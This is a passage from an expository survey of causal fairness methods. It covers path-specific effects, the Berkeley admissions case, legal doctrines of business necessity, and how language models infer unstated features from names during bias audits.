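Nabi and Shpitser start from the predictor. Of all the statistical models they could fit to the data, they choose the one that fits best while keeping the forbidden path effect within a tolerable range:

maximise the likelihood of the data, subject to ε_l ≤ path effect ≤ ε_u.

They describe the fitted model as a "fair world" that lies as close as possible to the real one. But a new applicant comes from the real world, where forbidden influences have already shaped her career. Nobody knows what her career break would have been in the fair world, so they average over the possible values. Maria's prediction would be based on her gender and age, with her break and experience averaged out, so two women of the same age would receive the same score whatever their careers had been.

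A test of the method used the Adult dataset, which records the incomes and circumstances of 48,842 people. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year without letting gender affect the prediction, either directly or through marital status. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times higher if she had been treated as a man along these two paths. Limiting that ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Deleting gender from the model left accuracy at 82% but did not remove gender's influence through marital status.

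Chiappa and Gillam attribute much of this loss to the averaging, which discards legitimate information about each person. On the same dataset with the same forbidden paths, their method reached 80.2% accuracy after 8,000 training steps and 79.4% after 15,000. By then the penalty had removed most of the dependence between gender and the inferred factor behind marital status. After 20,000 steps accuracy fell to 74.0%, about what a classifier that ignores its inputs would achieve, so the method's advantage depends on when training stops.

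Averaging requires only the distribution of breaks in the fair world, while correcting Maria's break, like any propagated edit, requires an estimate of what she in particular would have done.

Later work improved the constraint method without changing its aim. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) rewrote the statistical model so that the forbidden effect is a single parameter they can set to zero. They also trained on past and new applicants together, treating the new applicants' outcomes as missing data, and no longer had to average out the new applicants' features. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) derived explicit formulas for the best predictor under such a constraint.

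### The part of a gap that no edit reveals

All the effects so far concern what would happen if someone's gender changed. Audits often begin instead with the observed gap between men's and women's average scores. In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim showed how to split that gap into a direct part, an indirect part and a spurious part, which comes from confounders such as age.

In the model with one mediator, suppose that the language model also gives points for age. The hospital's women are older on average, so age adds 4 points to the average woman's score and nothing to the average man's. Suppose also that U averages 1 in both groups. The women then average 52 + 4 = 56 and the men average 64, a gap of 8 points.

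| Part of the gap | What it compares | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | women with the label changed (62) and women as they are (56) | +6 |
| Indirect | women with label and break changed (68) and women with only the label changed (62) | +6 |
| Spurious | actual men (64) and women with label and break changed (68) | −4 |
| Whole gap | actual men (64) and actual women (56) | +8 |

In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) write the gap as direct − indirect − spurious. They subtract the last two parts because they measure them in the reverse direction. For the hospital, this gives 6 − (−6) − 4 = 8.

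The spurious part is the difference that remains between the two groups when both have the same gender. If the women were men and had men's breaks, they would average 68, while the actual men average 64 because they are younger. Editing Maria's gender can't reveal this difference, since her age stays the same in every version of her application. Editing her age would show how the model responds to age, but not that the hospital's male nurses are younger. The tester can learn that only from the hospital's records.

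The effect of an edit can therefore differ from the observed gap even when both are measured correctly. A propagated edit adds 12 points to the average woman's score, although the men are only 8 points ahead. If the women were even older, the gap could disappear while the model still penalised each of them for being a woman.

### When data cannot settle an effect

The toy models specify every equation. In practice, an analyst usually has only records of real decisions and a causal graph. If these determine the effect, statisticians say the effect is identified.

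With one mediator and no confounding, the average natural direct effect for women is

Σ [E(Y | A = 0, M = m) − E(Y | A = 1, M = m)] × P(M = m | A = 1),

where the sum runs over all lengths of break m. For each length, the analyst takes the difference between men's and women's average scores, then weights it by the share of women who took a break of that length. Every term comes from the records.

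Path-specific effects are harder to identify. Pearl found that some are not identified even when no hidden factor affects two variables at once, but left open which ones. Four years later, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) addressed this question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, giving graphical conditions under which controlled experiments can determine such an effect. They called the obstacle a recanting witness, a mediator that must take its new value along one path and its old value along another.

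Suppose a hospital accepts that nurses with less experience score lower, whatever the reason, but does not want to penalise a career break itself. The effect of gender that passes through the break directly to the score is then forbidden, while the effect that passes through the break and then experience is permitted. Removing only the forbidden effect means scoring Maria with the break she would have taken as a man and the experience she has after the break she took as a woman. The average result may depend on how these two breaks are related in the same person. Records show how long women's and men's breaks are, but never both breaks for one nurse.

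Nabi and Benkeser state the general result that, if the background factors are independent of one another, a path-specific effect is identified exactly when there is no recanting witness. Okanović and colleagues give a practical rule for meeting this condition, which is that it is sufficient to permit, along with each permitted mediator, every cause of it that the attribute affects. Under this rule, an analyst who permits experience also permits the career break. The hospital's policy breaks the rule. The policy in the earlier example forbade every path through the break, so it does not make the break a recanting witness.

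The obstacle limits what one can learn from data without assuming particular equations. In Chiappa and Gillam's linear model, the forbidden effect under the hospital's policy is δ + αμ. A tester who accepts that Maria would have taken a 1.5-year break as a man can also enter that break in a prompt with eight years' experience and read off the score.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids nested counterfactuals by using a theory that future randomised trials could test. Nabi and Shpitser illustrate the idea with smoking, which exposes people to both nicotine and smoke. A nicotine patch supplies nicotine without smoke, so it separates two routes that normally go together. Similarly, a woman's name on an otherwise unchanged application gives the model the gender label without the career that often accompanies it. The interventionist theory remains closely connected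 to the older theory based on nested counterfactuals, except where there is a recanting witness.

### Hidden causes and bounds

Unobserved confounding can prevent identification even with a single mediator. Suppose that poor health lengthens some nurses' breaks and also lowers the scores their managers give them, but the records don't mention health. If men otherwise take shorter breaks than women, then among nurses with equally long breaks, the men may be in worse health. Comparing their scores would mix the effect of gender with the effect of health. A language model that sees only the application cannot respond to an illness that the application gives no sign of, so hidden causes matter to a tester mainly when estimating how gender affects the break.

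Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses when an effect is not identified. The analyst can measure the hidden cause or a good proxy for it. They can switch to an identified effect that includes some additional paths, which gives a valid upper limit only if the effects along all those paths have the same sign. Or they can calculate bounds, a range that must contain the effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identified, because a predictor that is fair in the altered graph may not be fair in the real world.

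Methods for calculating bounds have since improved. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) assume a limit on the strength of hidden confounding and derive bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They then train a predictor to keep the worst case, the largest effect the bounds allow, small. In a simulation with confounding on the direct route, an ordinary predictor had a direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14. Training for fairness as if there were no confounding reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.06, and training on the worst case to between 0.00 and 0.01. The bounds contained the true effect only when the assumed limit was high enough, and in practice someone has to choose that limit from knowledge of the field or a rule of thumb.

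Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, avoid choosing such a limit. Their algorithm repeatedly samples causal models that fit both the data and the graph, then reports the range containing 95% of the resulting effects. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that United States courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. They estimated that the spurious effect of race was between 23 and 28 points. The estimate for age ranged from −26 to +32 points, so even the direction of its spurious effect is unknown.

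Rho and colleagues' formula holds race fixed at the same value for both groups and compares the groups' scores, as in the hospital example. They explain the result for race as what would happen if a defendant who was not African-American had been African-American, but the formula does not describe that change.

The narrow range for race also depends heavily on the graph. Rho and colleagues built their graph using a search algorithm and background knowledge, and it contained no causal path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects were zero by assumption, so the whole gap had to be spurious. Nabi and Shpitser had analysed COMPAS data with a graph in which race affects both prior convictions and the outcome directly. Using a model that approximated the tool's scores, they estimated that the direct effect of being African-American instead of white multiplied the odds of a high-risk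 prediction by 2.1. The studies grouped defendants differently, but that does not explain why one excluded a direct effect that the other found to be large. Rho and colleagues' algorithm can combine several candidate graphs, but they used only one for each attribute, so their range for race does not account for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

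## Deciding which features may carry an effect of gender or race

The formulas for path-specific effects can be used only after someone has chosen which paths to forbid. That choice also determines whether the three-year break stays in the application when Maria is changed to Mark. Two people can agree on every arrow in a causal graph and still disagree about which paths to permit.

### Admissions at Berkeley

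The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, the university admitted about 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants but only 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. In 1975 the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men and women within each of the 101 departments and found no significant difference. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

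This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a gap in the whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. In the six largest departments together, about 44% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants got in. But department A accepted 62% of men and 82% of women, and department F accepted 6% of men and 7% of women. Department A received 825 applications from men and only 108 from women, while department F received similar numbers from both.

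In the usual causal graph, gender affects admission directly and also through the choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, Pearl imagined an experiment in which every woman keeps her choice of department but changes the sex on her application form. If nothing else affects both department choice and admission, the average effect of this attribute swap is the average gap in admission rates within departments, weighted by the number of female applicants to each. For the six largest departments, the result is within 0.2 percentage points of zero.

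That average combines gaps in both directions. Women had a 20-point advantage in department A, while men had advantages of 3 and 4 points in two departments that received far more applications from women. A direct effect near zero therefore doesn't show that each department ignored gender.

The calculation also fails if department choice and admission share a hidden cause, as the statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel. Suppose a department admits 60% of in-state men and 40% of out-of-state men, but 50% of in-state women and 30% of out-of-state women. If half its male applicants and all its female applicants live in the state, it admits 50% of each sex, even though its admission rate for women is 10 points lower than for men with the same residency.

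*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* proposes a test that allows for hidden causes of this kind. For each department, the test takes the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for applicants who applied there and were rejected. If gender affects admission only through department choice, the two numbers cannot add up to more than 1. None of the six largest departments attracted more than a third of the men or of the women, so the sum is well below 1 for each of them. If hidden causes are possible, the figures are therefore compatible both with committees that ignored gender and with committees that considered it.

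### Whether department choice is a fair path

Suppose the committees ignored gender, so that the whole gap came from women's choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam say this effect "is not unfair". Applicants choose where to apply, and a department with few places has to reject most of its applicants. A committee that tried to offset the university-wide gap would have to prefer women to equally qualified men.

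One philosophical basis for this view is responsibility-sensitive egalitarianism, which starts from an equal distribution and accepts departures that result from people's responsible choices. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) includes it in a survey of theories of justice.

However, Bickel and his colleagues themselves wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes this passage and concludes that the outcome can be unfair even if the admissions decisions were not. If upbringing steered women's choice of field, it is also less clear that they were responsible for that choice in the egalitarian sense.

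Departments may have influenced where people applied. A department with a reputation for treating women badly, or with advertising that put them off, would receive fewer applications from women but could still admit women and men at the same rate. A university could also cut the budgets of departments that women preferred. The usual graph would not show this, because its variables describe individual applicants, not university policy.

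The two sides are partly judging different institutions. If the departments did nothing to discourage women, the first argument is a good defence of the admissions committees. It is a weak defence of the university and an even weaker one of the schools and families that shaped the applicants' choices. Similarly, a promotion panel might be right to count Maria's experience even if the hospital's working hours forced her to take the break. The tester therefore has to decide whose conduct the test is about. As *Fair Enough?* (2023) puts it, the causal structure "cannot say whether this channel of disparity is a fair one".

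### When the attribute affects the outcome itself

Some effects of a protected attribute seem fair to almost everyone. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) describes a transport department that predicts people's accident rates from their driving ability and uses the predictions to issue licences. Severe visual impairment is a disability, and so a protected attribute, but it makes people worse drivers. A person with this impairment would have received a different prediction without it, so the system violates counterfactual fairness. Beigang concludes that a system can be fair without being counterfactually fair.

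The example is a convincing argument against banning every effect. A path-specific rule avoids the problem by permitting the path through driving ability, but someone still has to decide to permit it. Beigang instead suggests a general criterion, causal relevance fairness, under which the attribute may affect the prediction no more than it affects the outcome being predicted. If an impairment raises someone's risk of an accident by 5 percentage points, it may raise the predicted risk by up to 5 points. The criterion would rule out predicting terrible results for a student because of a learning disability that only slightly affects their work.

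This criterion replaces a judgement about paths with a question of fact, but it does not take into account how the attribute came to affect the outcome. If women perform worse in senior posts because colleagues refuse to cooperate with them, the criterion would still let the hospital mark women down by the full difference in performance. The criterion also needs an outcome that is separate from past decisions. If an admissions system learned to predict whom earlier committees had accepted, any bias in those committees would count as an effect on the outcome, and the system could reproduce it.

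### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines two labels for recording this judgement. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory", such as department choice at Berkeley. A proxy is a descendant of the attribute that people think should not affect the decision, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. People decide which label to apply, so the same variable could receive either.

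The sceptical rule forbids every path unless it passes through a resolving variable, while the benevolent rule permits every path unless it passes through a proxy. Suppose the hospital labels experience as resolving and the applicant's name as a proxy, but doesn't label the career break or the rugby captaincy. The sceptical rule then forbids any path that passes only through unlabelled features, and the benevolent rule permits it.

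| Path from gender to score | Sceptical rule | Benevolent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Through the name | forbidden | forbidden |
| Through the break alone | forbidden | permitted |
| Through the break, then experience | permitted | permitted |
| Through the rugby captaincy | forbidden | permitted |

The default matters most for features that nobody thought to discuss, and a real résumé contains many of those.

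Kilbertus and colleagues also show how to remove the forbidden influence in a linear model. Suppose a manager's rating X depends on both gender A and experience E, and the hospital's score combines all three:

- X = αA + βE + N
- score = λ₁E + λ₂X + λ₃A

N is a background factor. With experience held fixed, changing gender changes the score by λ₂α + λ₃, which is zero if λ₃ = −λ₂α. If managers rate women two points below equally experienced men, the formula adds those points back to women's ratings before weighting them. A formula without access to gender can't make this correction, so in this example it would have to ignore the rating and lose its information about a nurse's work.

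The sceptical rule leads the hospital to the same policy that created a recanting witness, where the calculation required two different breaks for one nurse. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid this problem by setting experience directly instead of deriving it from one of the breaks, so they measure a different effect.

### Business necessity and the law

Later work on causal fairness uses the legal term "business necessity" for features that an employer may use because they matter to the job, even though they correlate with a protected attribute. Yu and colleagues, for example, divide the mediators in their hiring graph into those that business necessity justifies and those that amount to redlining, a term that comes from refusing services to certain neighbourhoods.

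In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) use the idea of business necessity to connect two standards that had seemed incompatible. Demographic parity is the appropriate standard if no feature counts as a business necessity, and predictive parity is appropriate if every feature does. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Most real policies treat some features as business necessities but not others.

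*Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes the difference in a model's scores from the extra difference created when a cut-off turns those scores into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a 51% chance of succeeding in a job and every woman 49%, and the employer hires anyone above 50%. The scores differ by 2 percentage points, but the hiring rates differ by 100. Weak business necessity permits only the difference in the scores, while strong business necessity also permits the extra difference created by the cut-off.

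American law made a similar distinction before computer scientists did. *Causal Fairness Analysis* matches the direct effect with disparate treatment, in which the employer would have treated a similar person from another group differently. Disparate impact concerns neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group. As Yu and colleagues described that doctrine in early 2026, a plaintiff first shows a disparity, often with the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate is compared with 80% of another's. The women's rate at Berkeley was 78% of the men's, which is below that threshold. Once the plaintiff has shown a disparity, the case depends on whether business necessity justifies the practice.

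In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the United States Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for better-paid jobs. Fewer Black applicants had diplomas, and the company had not shown that the work required one. The causal graph has the same structure as Berkeley's, with education as the mediator instead of department choice. The court did not accept that this mediator justified the disparity. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this doctrine, known as disparate impact.

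The European Union's race equality directive of 2000 used a comparable test, treating a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group as indirect discrimination unless the rule was an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of European non-discrimination law, applies conditional demographic parity to Berkeley admissions. This measure compares men and women within each department, and the apparent bias disappears. But someone has to choose to group by department, and that choice amounts to permitting the path through it.

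### What enforcing the rules can cost

Even if everyone agreed on the permitted paths, a policy that respects them could have bad results. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that has a fixed number of places and knows only each applicant's race and test score. Its decision makers all want more graduates and none objects to diversity, but they differ in how much weight they give diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy that uses no more places and that every decision maker prefers.

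In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both academic preparation and test scores. The college allowed race to affect admission through preparation, but not through the direct path from opportunities to test scores, which might reflect coaching for the test. The best policy that met this condition for every combination of race and score was a lottery in which all applicants had the same chance. Other policies produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group.

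An example with two groups and two possible scores, high and low, shows why. Suppose high scorers in the first group have the best chance of admission, 70%. Had they belonged to the second group, some would have scored high and others low. The rule requires their average chance then to be 70% as well. Nobody's chance exceeds 70%, so high and low scorers in the second group must both have a 70% chance. Low scorers in the first group would also have scored either high or low in the second, so their chance must be 70% too.

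The general theorem behind this example assumes that the features take finitely many values. It also assumes that people with the same values for the features race does not affect could have had any combination of values for the other features if their race had been different. Decisions can then depend only on the features that race does not affect, much as in Fawkes and Evans' result on discrete models. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but not by test score.

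A second theorem, which covers many more cases, shows that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. The same is true of two other causal definitions of fairness, which compare applicants by how they would fare if admitted. "Almost every" roughly means that a distribution chosen at random has no chance of being an exception. The theorem assumes that decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants of the same race, and disagree only about comparisons between races. It also excludes distributions in which many applicants are exactly equally valuable to the college.

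Defenders of causal fairness can reply that the lottery result fails if a change of race would shift everyone's test score by the same amount, because the college could then set cut-offs that differ by that amount. Fair Add, one of Kusner and colleagues' law-school predictors, relies on a similar assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a uniform shift unlikely, since race probably affects some people's scores differently from others'. Defenders can also reply that the lottery result doesn't apply to some versions of path-specific fairness, including Nabi and Shpitser's, which compare averages over broader groups of people. The second theorem usually still applies to these versions.

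A defender can also reject the theorems' standard of comparison, which counts only the decision makers' preferences about graduates and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong for a forbidden influence to decide an application may accept that fewer students will graduate in order to prevent it, just as courts accept fewer convictions to protect the innocent. They may also object to the preferred alternatives, which can set a different cut-off for each race. And the second theorem proves only that a better policy exists, not how much better it is.

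The results are a good reason to check what a path-specific rule would do to applicants before imposing it on admissions. They matter less for testing a language model, because a tester can report that Maria lost 11.5 points through the forbidden paths and still not require the hospital to reduce that effect to exactly zero.

### Paths missing from the graph

People can only forbid a path that the graph contains. Suppose an analyst lists Maria's career break but draws no arrow from gender to it. The indirect effect is then zero by assumption, just as the effects of race are in Rho and colleagues' COMPAS graph. In the model with one mediator, the analyst would calculate a total effect of 6 points instead of 12.

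The mistake may not show up in the data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal graphs can produce identical data yet lead to opposite verdicts. In one graph, the attribute affects the outcome only through an approved feature, and the most accurate predictor uses that feature. In the other, the most accurate predictor uses the attribute itself together with another feature, but it gives each person the same score as the first predictor does. No statistic computed from the scores and records can therefore distinguish the two graphs.

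Some researchers now ask language models to propose causal graphs. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the proposed graphs keep the path that a fairness analysis needs. It uses a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows, in which sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. In a sample of 100 simulated patients, the effect along this path was −0.572 (95% interval −0.695 to −0.440).

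The researchers gave the names and descriptions of the variables to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it for the arrows between them in three ways. They ran each method five times, estimated the effect of sex from each graph, and checked whether that effect was clearly negative, as it is with the published graph.

| How the model proposed arrows | Average number of missing, extra or reversed arrows | Runs with the correct verdict |
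|---|---|---|
| One pair of variables at a time | 17.8 | 1 of 5 |
| One variable at a time | 13.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Several whole graphs, then merged and revised | 9.4 | 0 of 5 |

The method with the most accurate graphs overall never gave the correct verdict. In four of its five runs, the final graph had no arrows out of sex, so the estimated effect of sex was exactly zero. The model's first graphs had included such arrows, but in three of those runs it deleted them when prompted to remove weakly justified ones. The pairwise method made the opposite error in four runs, adding a direct arrow from sex to the test score that is not in the published graph. One of its runs gave a clear effect in the wrong direction.

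Four classical algorithms, which infer arrows from the patients' data, did little better. Three found no path from sex to the test score. The fourth estimated a negative effect, but it found nine paths whose effects largely cancelled out, and the effect along the true path had the wrong sign.

The experiment covers one path, one small data sample and a language model that is now old, so it can't show how often current models would make these errors. It does show that a graph can be mostly right and still omit the one arrow the verdict depends on. Nagesh and colleagues suggest keeping every arrow that starts at a protected attribute unless the model outputs a reason for deleting it.

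## What a language model infers about features the prompt leaves out

A causal graph can also lack a path because the prompt leaves out a feature on that path. Maria's application doesn't mention children, but a language model may score it as if the name "Maria" made young children more likely. Children would then be an inferred feature, one that the prompt doesn't state and the model fills in partly from the attribute. An attribute swap can therefore change the inferred features as well as the name, even though the rest of the prompt stays the same.

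Suppose the model behaves as if Maria had a 60% chance of having young children and Mark a 20% chance. It starts from 60 points, deducts 10 for young children in proportion to that chance, and deducts 2 from every woman. Maria's score is 60 − (0.6 × 10) − 2 = 52 and Mark's is 60 − (0.2 × 10) = 58. The swap shows a gap of 6 points, of which 2 are a response to gender itself and 4 come from the difference in their assumed chances of having young children.

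In general, the score for an applicant with attribute a is

score(a) = Σ s(a, f) × P(f | a, rest of the text),

where the sum runs over the possible values f of the inferred feature. Here s(a, f) is the score for someone with that attribute and that feature, and P is the weight the model gives to the feature after reading the prompt. A swap changes a in both places. A language model need not calculate these probabilities explicitly, since the formula only describes how its scores behave.

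### Information equivalence in surveys

Survey researchers faced this problem before language models existed. In many of their experiments, people read about an imaginary situation in which one detail varies at random, and the researchers compare the answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, pointed out that random variation is not enough. The two versions must also leave readers with the same beliefs about the background, a condition they call information equivalence:

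B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every respondent.

Z is the version of the text, and B is the respondent's beliefs about features that the varied detail would not affect in the real world.

To predict when the condition fails, they describe a "realistic Bayesian" reader, who knows roughly which features go together in the world and uses that knowledge to update on every new fact. This reader responds to correlations, whether or not one feature causes the other. At a hospital whose male nurses are younger on average, the reader would guess that Mark is younger than Maria. Inferring features from a name is therefore like selecting the male applicants from the hospital's files, but the tester wanted to change one applicant's gender without changing her age.

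Dafoe and colleagues tested the prediction on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons that was described as either a democracy or not a democracy. The researchers then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, covering ten background features such as its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, beliefs about all ten differed between the groups. People who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States.

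Asking respondents to think of the situation in the abstract did not help. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on region, wealth, religion, race or oil. The most effective version used a story in which chance decided the form of government. A gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and the army took power only if the president died. All the versions still showed that people were less willing to attack a democracy, so a failure of information equivalence makes a result hard to interpret but does not necessarily reverse it.

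Race and gender are harder cases. Dafoe and colleagues repeated and extended a 2013 experiment by the political scientist Christopher DeSante, in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. DeSante had stated how good a worker each applicant was, hoping to separate racial animus from beliefs about work. In the repeat, this detail made most of the respondents' other beliefs similar across names, but the name still affected whether they thought the applicant had grown up poor and was likely to have another child within two years. The researchers could not easily imagine a story in which chance decides someone's race, so they could not use the remedy that worked best for democracy.

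Under this definition, testers must also choose whether the model's inferences about a career break should stay fixed. They should stay fixed only if the tester wants to measure the effect of gender that doesn't pass through career breaks. Inferences about Maria's age should stay fixed under any edit.

### What else a name signals

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers fictitious résumés under names more common among either White or Black Americans. Many audits of language models reuse these names, which differ in class as well as race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) groups the names by the education of the mothers who typically choose them. The highest group contains 11 of the 18 White names and none of the 14 Black names, while the lowest contains two Black names and no White names.

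A gap in the model's output between two such names could therefore be a response to race, class or both. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which signals race and gender only through names, acknowledges that its design cannot separate race from class.

Morla and colleagues measured how strongly models associate race with socioeconomic status, using names from AgentFairBench, their benchmark of hiring, lending and medical decisions. They showed each of its 30 names, without any profile, to four models from three companies and asked what race, gender and socioeconomic status the name suggested. All four models identified the intended race in every rating, but their ratings of status varied much more. One model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while another, from the Qwen family, rated none of them that way. No model rated a White-coded name as lower status.

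Ten human volunteers rated the same names. They also identified the race each name suggested every time. They rated Black-coded names as lower status in 56% of ratings and never rated White-coded names that way. The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so these results are only a rough benchmark.

Judging by their answers to a direct question, one model almost always treats the same name swap as a change of class, and another never does. Two models could therefore show equal racial gaps in hiring for different reasons. The probe also found that names can signal national origin. The human raters read Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born 95% of the time, so Morla and colleagues do not interpret any result for those names as an effect of race. One of the names is Maria Rodriguez. If our Maria had that surname, renaming her Mark Walsh would change her apparent national origin as well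 as her gender.

Models fill in religion and politics as well as class and race. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to invent details about people, given a name or an explicit label. GPT-4o-mini described 86% of people with women's names as Christian, but only 54% of people with men's names. Cohere's Command R+ described 25% of the men as politically conservative and 4% of the women. The details also depended on whether the prompt stated an attribute or implied it through a name. GPT-4o-mini described 50% of people with Black-coded names as lower class, but only 14% of people it was told were Black.

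One way to separate the signals is to vary them independently. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an audit set in Chile, first compares men's and women's names that carry no particular status. It then uses high-status and low-status names for each gender. This shows whether the effect of gender differs by class, provided the names don't differ in some other way that matters. This method requires prior research on how people in Chile perceive each name.

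### The same problem with prices

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) give the most detailed demonstration that models fill in missing features. They tested whether a language model could stand in for grocery shoppers in a pricing experiment. For each of 40 categories, such as soft drinks and pet food, they chose one top seller and set 11 prices for it, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20%. They told GPT-4o-mini to play a customer and asked it 50 times at each price whether it would buy the product.

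Before looking at purchases, the researchers asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase of the product, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. These things go together in a real shop, but changing today's price in an experiment cannot change what the customer paid last month.

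Gui and Toubia put the same purchase questions to a sample of 1,000 people representative of the United States, and excluded 9 who failed attention checks. People bought less as the price rose, whereas the model's purchases first rose with price and then fell, even when the data for a price of zero were left out. A plausible explanation is that the model assumes from a low price that the product is about to expire and that its competitors are cheap too, which makes a discount less of a bargain.

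Their theoretical explanation is that the prompt can be read as asking either what a customer does when someone sets the price to $5 or what customers do when the price happens to be $5. In Pearl's notation, the first question concerns P(purchase | do(price)) and the second P(purchase | price). Language models learn mostly from records of situations nobody controlled, so they may well answer the second question. A better model does not solve this, because it cannot answer both questions correctly from the same prompt.

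### What it costs to add context

Stating the missing facts in the prompt is only a partial remedy. Describing each simulated customer's demographics brought the model's purchases closer to people's, but did not fix the curve. When Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a competing product, using Coca-Cola as their example, the model no longer had to guess that price but gave it far too much weight. The simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often ignore the competitor's price or care about other things.

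In another test, they described each customer with 14 demographic variables and then added measures such as attitudes to spending, financial literacy and personality, up to 30 variables in all. The first additions made the predictions more accurate, but beyond a certain point, more variables made them worse. These results suggest that a feature's effect on the score often depends on whether the prompt states the feature or the model infers it, contrary to the assumption behind the formula at the start of this section.

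Lin, Yun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found another problem in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They gave simulated users a fixed age and sex, then put each user through two conditions in parallel conversations. In one experiment, an assistant praised a film in one conversation and criticised it in the other. In separate branches of each conversation, the researchers asked the user about race, citizenship and politics. A real person's race does not depend on what an assistant has just said about a film, so any difference in the answers between conditions shows that the model is no longer simulating the same person.

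Most of the models showed such differences. The researchers then added details to the user descriptions, two at a time, and checked again. In their survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the differences larger in several models. Adding religion or answers to questions chosen for their relevance to the topic tended to reduce them. General background information can therefore make a comparison worse until the prompt includes the relevant details.

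A tester can use the same check on Maria's application. After showing the model each version of the application, the tester asks in a separate run how old the applicant is. If the answers differ between Maria and Mark, the swap has changed an inferred feature that gender does not affect. Even if the answers about age are similar, the model may still infer different things about children or income.

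Extra details also have to be believable. Dafoe and colleagues note that the more features a researcher specifies, the more likely the description is to seem implausible to readers. For example, it would be strange for an application for promotion to include the statement "I have no children." The model would no longer have to guess whether the applicant has children, but the odd statement might lead it to infer something else about them.

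### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to explain the experiment's design to the model without adding facts about the customer. They told the model that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the randomisation. This reduced the average error in every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 percentage points to 40.

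The gain was useful, but the predictions were still poor. The new instruction also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert on customers, so the disclosure may not explain all of the gain. Training GPT-4o-mini on the survey answers reduced the error far more, to 13 points on product types left out of the training data. Describing the experiment in both training and testing reduced it further, to 11 points.

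A model that connects a product's price with a competitor's price can also connect a name that signals gender or race with income or seniority, even if the other words in the prompt stay fixed. In a pricing experiment, a change in the inferred past prices is always an error. But gender may really affect whether someone takes a career break, so whether a break inferred from a woman's name should stay fixed depends on which effect the tester wants to measure.

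This remedy works less well for bias tests. Gui and Toubia wanted to predict what people would do, whereas a bias test measures what the model itself does. A tester could tell the model that someone had picked the name on the application at random, but the hospital's ordinary prompts would not include this statement, so the test could miss the inferences that affect real applicants.

### From inference to decision

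A path through an inferred feature affects the decision only if the attribute changes what the model infers and that inference changes the decision. In the example of Maria's children, the first change is the difference between 60% and 20%, the second is the 10-point deduction, and their product is the 4-point effect. Name probes like Morla and colleagues' test only whether the attribute changes the inference.

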